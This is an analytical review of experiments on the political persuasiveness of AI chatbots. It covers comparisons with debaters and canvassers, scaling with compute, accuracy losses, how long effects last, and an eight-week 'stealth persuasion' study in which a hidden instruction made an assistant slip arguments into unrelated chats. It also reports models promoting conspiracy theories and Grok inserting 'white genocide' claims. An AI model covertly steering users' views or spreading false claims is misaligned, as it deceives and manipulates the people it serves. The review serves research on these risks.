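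The conversations work mainly by supplying evidence. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. A single message written for each person kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth that distinguishes a chatbot from an advertisement therefore seems to account for a minor part of the change.

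A model can persuade people with evidence that isn't true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

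### Against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

The fullest comparison with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an unidentified partner, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The partner was a person or one of several leading AI models, which the researchers had told to rely on information. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

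The researchers gave the humans many advantages:

- **Selected laypeople** were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues that everyone argued about and were paid for about eight hours of research.
- **Professional canvassers** came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

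All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

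The models moved people by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. No individual human reliably beat the AI average.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what it would have written at any point. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero.

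### An AI that types at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the gap by adding a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about the debaters' length.

The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI. People stayed in conversation with the two versions of the AI for about the same number of turns, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from holding their attention for longer. Word for word, then, the models argued about as well as very good human debaters, and their advantage came from producing more text.

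Information density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, fell from about 37 to 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of humans and models, information density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants seemed mostly unable to tell when a partner gave them false information.

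This evidence strongly supports an effect of volume, but it is weaker evidence for an effect of the number of claims. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects, and people also found the slowed AI less enjoyable and less understanding. In a partial check in *Just the Facts*, telling the model to be brief halved its words and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no sign of a loss in persuasion. If persuasion depends on proportional changes in the number of claims, the drop of 4.2 points in the British experiment implies a loss of about 1.5 points from this smaller cut. That is at the very edge of the interval for the conspiracy experiment, so the two results are only just compatible. Together they suggest that moderate brevity reduces persuasion only slightly.

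The typing interface also limited the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start writing while their partner was replying. A campaign that gave its staff a library of ready-made answers might close some of the gap without using AI.

### Why earlier averages showed no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The models' average advantage was 0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If one SD is 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the AI's lead of 8.2 points over random laypeople is 0.33 SD, which is far outside that interval.

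Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. The format probably mattered at least as much as the models' age. Seven comparisons tested a single message written by a model against a single message written by a human, usually of similar length. Writing faster gives a model no advantage in that format, so the result resembles the tie between the slowed AI and the debaters.

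When the meta-analysis accounted for format, model and subject together, models did about 0.5 SD better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. That estimate comes from fitting six parameters to 12 data points, so it is weak evidence. The results behind the original average also vary a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

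Two of the conversational comparisons come from Chen and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a video. The newer experiments show that leading models are more persuasive than people when both use text chat. These results do not contradict the earlier finding, because the newer experiments did not compare the models with a good video advertisement, which is what campaigns buy.

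### Getting people to act

People often try to change someone's opinion in order to get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on both opinions and actions in two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with a model for about seven minutes, participants could sign a petition on a separate website with their name and email address.

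Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while the rise in signing was equivalent to at least 0.39, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 50 points. The effect on behaviour was therefore larger than on opinion, contrary to the common assumption that actions are always harder to change.

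The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures. They found no correlation across 15 combinations of model and prompt (r = 0.05) or across eight strategies (r = 0.18). But with so few data points, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

Other results are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Of the eight prompts, the one to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United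 States, where the models changed preferences mainly among a candidate's opponents and raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters.

A forecaster therefore cannot predict behaviour by applying a standard discount to the results of an opinion survey. A model that changes opinions 50% more than another may not bring in any more signatures or donations. Opinion surveys could also miss much of what a campaign gains by prompting its own supporters to act, since those supporters already agree with it and their opinions have little room to move.

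In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers at raising donations. Participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Having to type may have put the canvassers at a particular disadvantage, because they normally work by talking to people.

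Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are small commitments that participants could make within minutes of the conversation. Voting usually comes days or weeks later, and none of these experiments measured it, so for now the results are a better guide to fundraising and petitions than to elections.

### How much of the effect lasts

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference had lasted. To do this, they checked whether people who had moved further during the conversation were still further from their starting point. If everyone who did not return had lost the whole effect, the share would be 25%.

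Comparing the two groups directly at follow-up gives a similar share, 26%, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because a quarter of 2.9 points is less than one point, and detecting a difference that small would take a much larger experiment.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it was left (plausibly anywhere from 3% to 26%). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

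These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and slowly later. If 62% of the remaining change disappeared every month, as in the first month of the tuition experiment, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differed, but the pattern fits Zaller's distinction between fresh considerations and lasting ones.

A forecaster could set the lasting share in the population formula at 0.25 to 0.4 after a month and 0.05 to 0.25 after five to ten months. With the one-month values, a policy conversation that initially moves people by 13 points would have a lasting effect of 3 to 5 points, and an American presidential conversation that initially moves stated votes by 1.1 to 1.5 points would have a lasting effect of 0.3 to 0.6 points. The presidential estimate is within the 0 to 1 points suggested earlier for ordinary campaign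 messages.

For any action a person can complete during or just after the conversation, however, the lasting share is 1. The charity kept the money participants had already given, even though the effect on donations had also disappeared when they got a new bonus to share about four and a half months later.

### What the experiments leave out

All of these researchers paid people to take part, and few people would spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot without being paid. In the American election study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

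The conversations were all typed. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech, so they could have made many more claims in person. An AI that speaks aloud must also keep to a pace that a listener can follow. If the AI's lead comes from making more claims, it should be smaller in spoken conversation, though the experiments did not test this.

**Trust.** The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Outperforming strangers is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with the friends, relatives and doctors who do much of our everyday persuading.

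**Opposition.** Participants heard no opposing case, either during the conversation or afterward. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories that a later correction could reverse the effect. Voters may hear from both campaigns' chatbots, and an experiment could imitate this by having each participant talk to one chatbot and then to the other a few days later.

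## How persuasion changes as models improve

Companies replace their language models every few months, so a forecast has to cover models that no one has tested yet. Researchers usually test many models in the same experiment, fit a line relating persuasion to some measure of how advanced each model is, and extend the line. How far to trust the extension depends largely on why the more advanced models did better.

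### Single written messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) applied this method to short written messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 adults. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the most advanced models of early 2024. A message from a model of average size, with 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

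Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. On the fitted line, persuasion rises by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm), so going from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds only as much as going from 7 to 70 billion. Returns may have diminished even faster among the largest models. If Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the line predicts it would be almost 5 points more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B, but they found no significant difference between the two. However, letting the line bend did not significantly improve the fit.

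To find out why size helped, the researchers scored each message for task completion, meaning whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and once the researchers accounted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasion. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict it either. The most advanced models already had perfect scores, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected little further gain from size. The version published a year later, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), more cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator". The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a model's size could affect its messages in ways they did not score.

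If the explanation is right, much of the slope comes from small models learning to write a coherent argument, an improvement that can happen only once. But this finding comes from 2024 models, each writing a single message without special training in persuasion, so it is weak evidence of what a later model could do in a conversation.

### Nineteen models in conversation

The same team then tested conversations on a much larger scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. The conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, were more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more.

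This time the researchers measured size by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model to predict text. Each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). They estimated the effect of the most advanced models at 10.6 points. They also tried a flexible curve, but it did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line in the logarithm of compute, according to the 2025 preprint, which gives the full methods.

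That average covers two groups of models with different results. The researchers gave one group of open models identical post-training, so that little but size varied between them, and the gain in that group was 1.83 points per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). Grok 3, for example, had used about 12 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, but was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

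The slope for models that companies have post-trained is less certain but more relevant, because those are the models most people use. Some of the open models were very small, the smallest with half a billion parameters, so the open models' steeper slope may again come partly from the weakest ones failing to hold a sensible conversation.

### Post-training, prompts and percentages

Other changes often raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute did. The table shows the gains Hackenburg and colleagues found, in points on the 0 to 100 scale and as a percentage of the starting effect.

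| Change | Starting effect | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, company models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
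| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that scored the persuading model's replies by predicting how much each would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the 51% gain that the abstract gives as the largest from post-training. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

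The 51% gain here is relative and equals about 3 percentage points. It does not mean that 51% more of the public changes its mind. The conversations about the 2024 American presidential race moved stated votes by 1.1 to 1.5 points, so a 51% improvement there would add 0.6 to 0.8 points. Adding 3 points instead would more than triple the effect. Nobody has tested whether gains carry over from policy issues to elections as percentages or as points.

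Percentage gains from different methods also overlap. Compounding the 51% gain with the 27% gain from prompting would give a total gain of 92%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick the combinations of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation that should work best, the effect was 15.9 points, 69% above the average combination. Among people who had disagreed at the outset, it was 26.1 points.

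Personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried giving the model each person's opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included nine further facts about the person, and using a personalised reward model. None of these methods added more than 1 point. The average gain of 5% is at the lower end of the range suggested earlier for tailoring, and comes from a much larger experiment than the others.

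It remains unclear how post-training makes models more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, fine-tuning (further training on examples) with about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect. In October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reported nearly the opposite. The researchers trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests, then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, who read personalised texts on ten issues, the fine-tuning increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy training alone. Further training the model to prefer more persuasive arguments to less persuasive ones added only 0.03.

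These results may be compatible. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably writes poor arguments about whether to keep the penny, one of the issues in the experiment, so the fine-tuning may have partly repaired the damage. The *Science* team started with models that could already hold a normal conversation. The estimate for the final stage is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the *change* in people's answers, which usually varies less than the answers themselves, so they can't be converted to points as if they were ordinary SD effects.

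### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference in persuasiveness between models and between prompts to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Of the eight prompts they tried, the one to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim came with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

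The number of claims does not explain every gain in persuasion. In the open models, choosing replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better claims or better timing.

The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared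 with about one for the average combination.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model told to supply more facts runs short of true ones. Telling GPT-4o to supply more facts raised its number of claims from under 10 to over 25, and the accuracy figures imply that only about half of the extra claims were true.

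A company could perhaps prevent this loss of accuracy by making the model look facts up. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate, so greater scale doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Forecasters shouldn't assume that more persuasive models will produce more misinformation.

### The frontier models of 2025

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. All three had worked on the earlier experiment in which a chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements, but models from the summer of 2025 clearly did better. They raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. They shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9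 for a campaign advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to play, so the researchers had to estimate its effect from their earlier experiment.

These figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy, not points on a 0 to 100 scale. On these two issues, the chatbots of 2025 were roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive as the advertisements campaigns already use, at least among people paid to talk to them.

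In November 2025, the researchers ran a second experiment with four models that argued against each person's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. The gap between Claude and Grok is clear, but Claude's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Chen, Kalla and Le's results only partly support their conclusion that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The newer models beat the advertisements where an older one had not, but the experiments differed in participants and other details. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult test of expert knowledge but was the least persuasive of the four models. General ability may be necessary for persuasion, but it does not predict which of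 several capable models will persuade best.

Their results also complicate the information-density explanation. They used the same information prompt as the *Science* experiments, and on average it did not increase persuasion. In the second experiment it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Urging people to act, for example by calling a state representative, correlated most strongly with persuasion, but a model may do this mainly when someone already seems convinced.

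"More facts, more persuasion" therefore describes the models of early 2025 well, but it may not hold for every later model. Testing a model with a single prompt can also badly understate how persuasive it can be. With the information prompt alone, GPT-5 would have looked about half as persuasive as it was.

### Extending the line

The slope from the *Science* experiments gives a simple extrapolation. Start at 10.6 points, the effect of the most advanced models of early 2025, and add 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in training compute:

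effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × number of tenfold increases

The effect may instead saturate, approaching a ceiling as each tenfold increase closes the same share of the remaining gap. Suppose the ceiling is 15.9 points, the effect of the best combinations in those experiments, which leaves a gap of 5.3 points. If the first tenfold increase still adds 1.59 points, it closes 30% of the gap and leaves 3.7 points. The second closes 30% of that, adding 1.1 points.

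| Training compute | Straight line | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 times as much | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 100 times as much | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| A million times as much | 20.1 | 15.3 |

The two methods differ by only half a point over two tenfold increases. Uncertainty about the slope matters more, since the straight line gives anywhere from 12.7 to 14.9 points across the slope's interval. The slope for company models gives 11.2 points instead, with a range from 8.2 to 14.3. The choice between the two methods matters only much further out, where there are no data to settle it. The ceiling of 15.9 is also an assumption, and a better-trained model could exceed it.

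This line can reasonably be extended by at most about two tenfold increases in compute. The models behind it cover more than four tenfold increases, but the companies' own models, which matter most, cover only about two and a half. Because the horizontal axis is compute, a forecast for a particular year also needs a forecast of how much compute companies will use. The axis counts only the compute used in learning to predict text, so a model improved mainly through later training can become more persuasive without moving along it. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points at about the same estimated compute, which is more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase.

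Experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues already provide one rough check. Leading models moved British participants by about 13 points on the same kind of scale, which is within the range of the straight line for one or two tenfold increases and shows no sign of a sudden jump. But the conversations were about five minutes longer and covered different issues, so the agreement may be partly luck.

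### What could flatten the curve

The ends of an attitude scale limit how much persuasion a study can measure, but that limit is distant. Suppose half the participants start at 80 out of 100 and half at 30. If a conversation moves everyone a quarter of the way to 100, the first group gains 5 points and the second 17.5, for an average of about 11. Doubling that average would require moving everyone half of the way, and complete agreement would bring it to 45. People's reluctance to move that far probably matters sooner, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits.

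**Reading speed limits how much a model gains by writing faster.** In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbot wrote 757 words in a typical conversation. An adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need about three minutes to read that, and over half an hour to read ten times as much. AI's lead over human persuaders came partly from writing faster, but writing faster stops helping once a model fills all the time a person is willing to spend reading.

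People have limited attention. Paid study participants may skim a long reply, and people who are not being paid can leave. A more capable model might hold their interest for longer, but it would still compete with everything else they could be doing.

A sensible persuader uses the best arguments first, so later ones should add less. The evidence loosely fits this. Across prompts in the *Science* experiments, each claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion. In the experiment with the slowed AI, going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with another 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. The two figures come from different models and designs, but a lower second figure is what we would expect if the first dozen claims account for most of the persuasion. However, a model that can research a question might add to the supply of good arguments by finding true and relevant evidence that no campaign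 has used.

### How far the tests lag behind

By late 2026, the models used to estimate the 1.59-point slope were at least a year and a half old. The second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le tested models from November 2025 or earlier, and the paper appeared in March 2026. Companies have released several generations of models since, and their published safety tests add less evidence on persuasion than one might hope.

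*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Some people talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured the same side. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation.

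Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with its predecessors and reports "no significant uplift". This is direct evidence against a large jump between two generations of one company's models, though a gain of a point or two could easily be too small to reach significance.

Other tests use no people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a persuasion test in which one model tries to get an older model to say a codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, but tricking a model into saying a word has little to do with changing a voter's mind.

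In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) show that how models rank on persuasion depends heavily on the test. They ran nine automated tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly with another AI model playing the person to be persuaded. They then compared the tests' rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.25 for the eight reliable tests, and zero among the five most advanced models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise reports that model rankings on manipulation did not carry over from one task to another.

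Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game and scored zero. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against 63% for the median model. A model's score can therefore fall because its company has made it less willing to manipulate, even though its ability to do so has grown. On most tests of honest persuasion, by contrast, models with greater general ability ranked higher. This is weak evidence that persuasion is still improving, because an AI model playing a voter may respond quite differently from a real voter.

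Until someone tests the newest models on people, a forecaster could start from the 13 points measured in 2026 for paid participants' text conversations about a policy. For models with 100 times the training compute, a fair best guess is 15 points. The increase of about 2 points is midway between the gains predicted by the slope for company models and the slope for all models. The range should run from 13 points, if persuasion has already leveled off, to 20, if compute adds its full 3.2 points and post-training adds as much as it did between the two versions of GPT-4o.

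## Converting survey results into effects in ordinary use

The 15-point forecast for newer models applies to people researchers pay to hold a political conversation. In ordinary life, somebody has to start that conversation. A company could have its assistant insert political arguments into chats about other subjects, a campaign could advertise for people to talk to its chatbot, or voters could ask about politics themselves. How much of the survey effect remains depends on which of these happens.

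### Eight weeks with a steered assistant

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They use "stealth persuasion" to mean slipping arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user.

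They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing small paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip. Those who already used another assistant could bring their preferences with them. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

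- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Single conversation (632).** These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.
- **Control (1,106).** These people used the ordinary assistant and had a survey conversation about something unrelated.

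Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was supposed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on topics like jobs, taxes or automation, and to add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

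The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The average member had about 65 conversations, and basic income came up in about two of them.

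Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the side the assistant argued (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. Stealth persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (17 to 25).

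The stealth effect was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a single advertisement moved a candidate's rating in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The table splits the gap between the two effects into two steps, calculated from figures that Velez and colleagues report but do not present in this form.

| Measure | Effect (SD) | Times smaller than the row above |
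|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 | |
| Stealth persuasion, effect on the exposed | 0.068 | 5.3 |
| Stealth persuasion, effect on everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 2.0 |

Limited exposure accounts for the factor of 2. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives the effect on people who encountered the argument. Even if the argument had reached everybody, it would probably have had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

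Three things could explain that remaining factor of about 5: fading effects, weaker messages, and differences between the people who encountered the argument and everyone else.

The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but many of the stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey, so their effects had time to fade. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, participants were paid to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. If a typical stealth argument was also about three weeks old, fading would explain a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained.

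Velez and colleagues also looked at the 24% of respondents who, within a day of the final survey, had a conversation in which basic income could naturally have come up. The effect on exposed people in this group was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This also suggests fading, but the evidence is weak because basic income was mentioned in only 11% of these conversations, so most of these people had probably not seen the argument in the past day. Chance, or differences between these people and other participants, may explain part of the result.

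**Weaker messages.** In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Brevity alone probably doesn't account for a factor of 3 in the effect, because in the experiment with the slowed AI, cutting the number of claims by two thirds removed less than a third of the effect. A remark in the middle of an answer about something else is also easier to ignore than an argument in a conversation about the subject.

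The arguments against basic income were especially weak and often began with concessions about its benefits before raising doubts. Stealth persuasion moved supporters of basic income by only 0.022 SD, while the open conversation moved them by 0.42 SD, about nineteen times as much. For opponents, the figures were 0.057 and 0.22 SD, about a fourfold difference. These subgroup estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a better-written instruction could have closed some of the gap between stealth and open persuasion.

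People who talked to the assistant about money, work or policy were the most likely to see the argument. They may have been harder or easier to persuade than other people, and the experiment cannot show which.

The overall ratio of 10 is uncertain. It falls to about 5 at the top of the confidence interval for stealth persuasion, and the bottom of the interval corresponds to no stealth effect. The ratio also compares the two methods at the moment most favourable to the open conversation. If 25% to 40% of that conversation's effect lasted for a month, as in the experiments described earlier, the remaining effect would be 0.09 to 0.14 SD, or roughly three to four times the stealth effect at the end of the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

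The experiment also tested whether repeated exposure adds up. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The researchers also used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because the confidence interval includes an increase in the effect of 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is more than the whole average effect.

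### What users noticed

The stealth group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing both to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend. In standard deviations, the instruction reduced people's willingness to keep using the platform about three times as much as it changed their opinions.

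The stealth group did not trust the platform less, and any difference in how many messages they sent was too small to detect. But the weekly payments gave them a reason to keep using the platform whatever they thought of it. Users of a commercial assistant can switch to a competitor without losing any money, so a company might lose more users than the experiment suggests.

Arguing more openly would make the problem worse. People rated the survey chatbot 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade" when it argued about basic income than when it discussed an unrelated topic. Velez and colleagues also took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations, generated the replies an openly persuasive assistant would have given, and scored both versions with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs.

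### How a determined company might do better or worse

Several aspects of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Attitudes to basic income should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the assistant and added features that steered everyone towards economic subjects. They estimate that without those features, the argument would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

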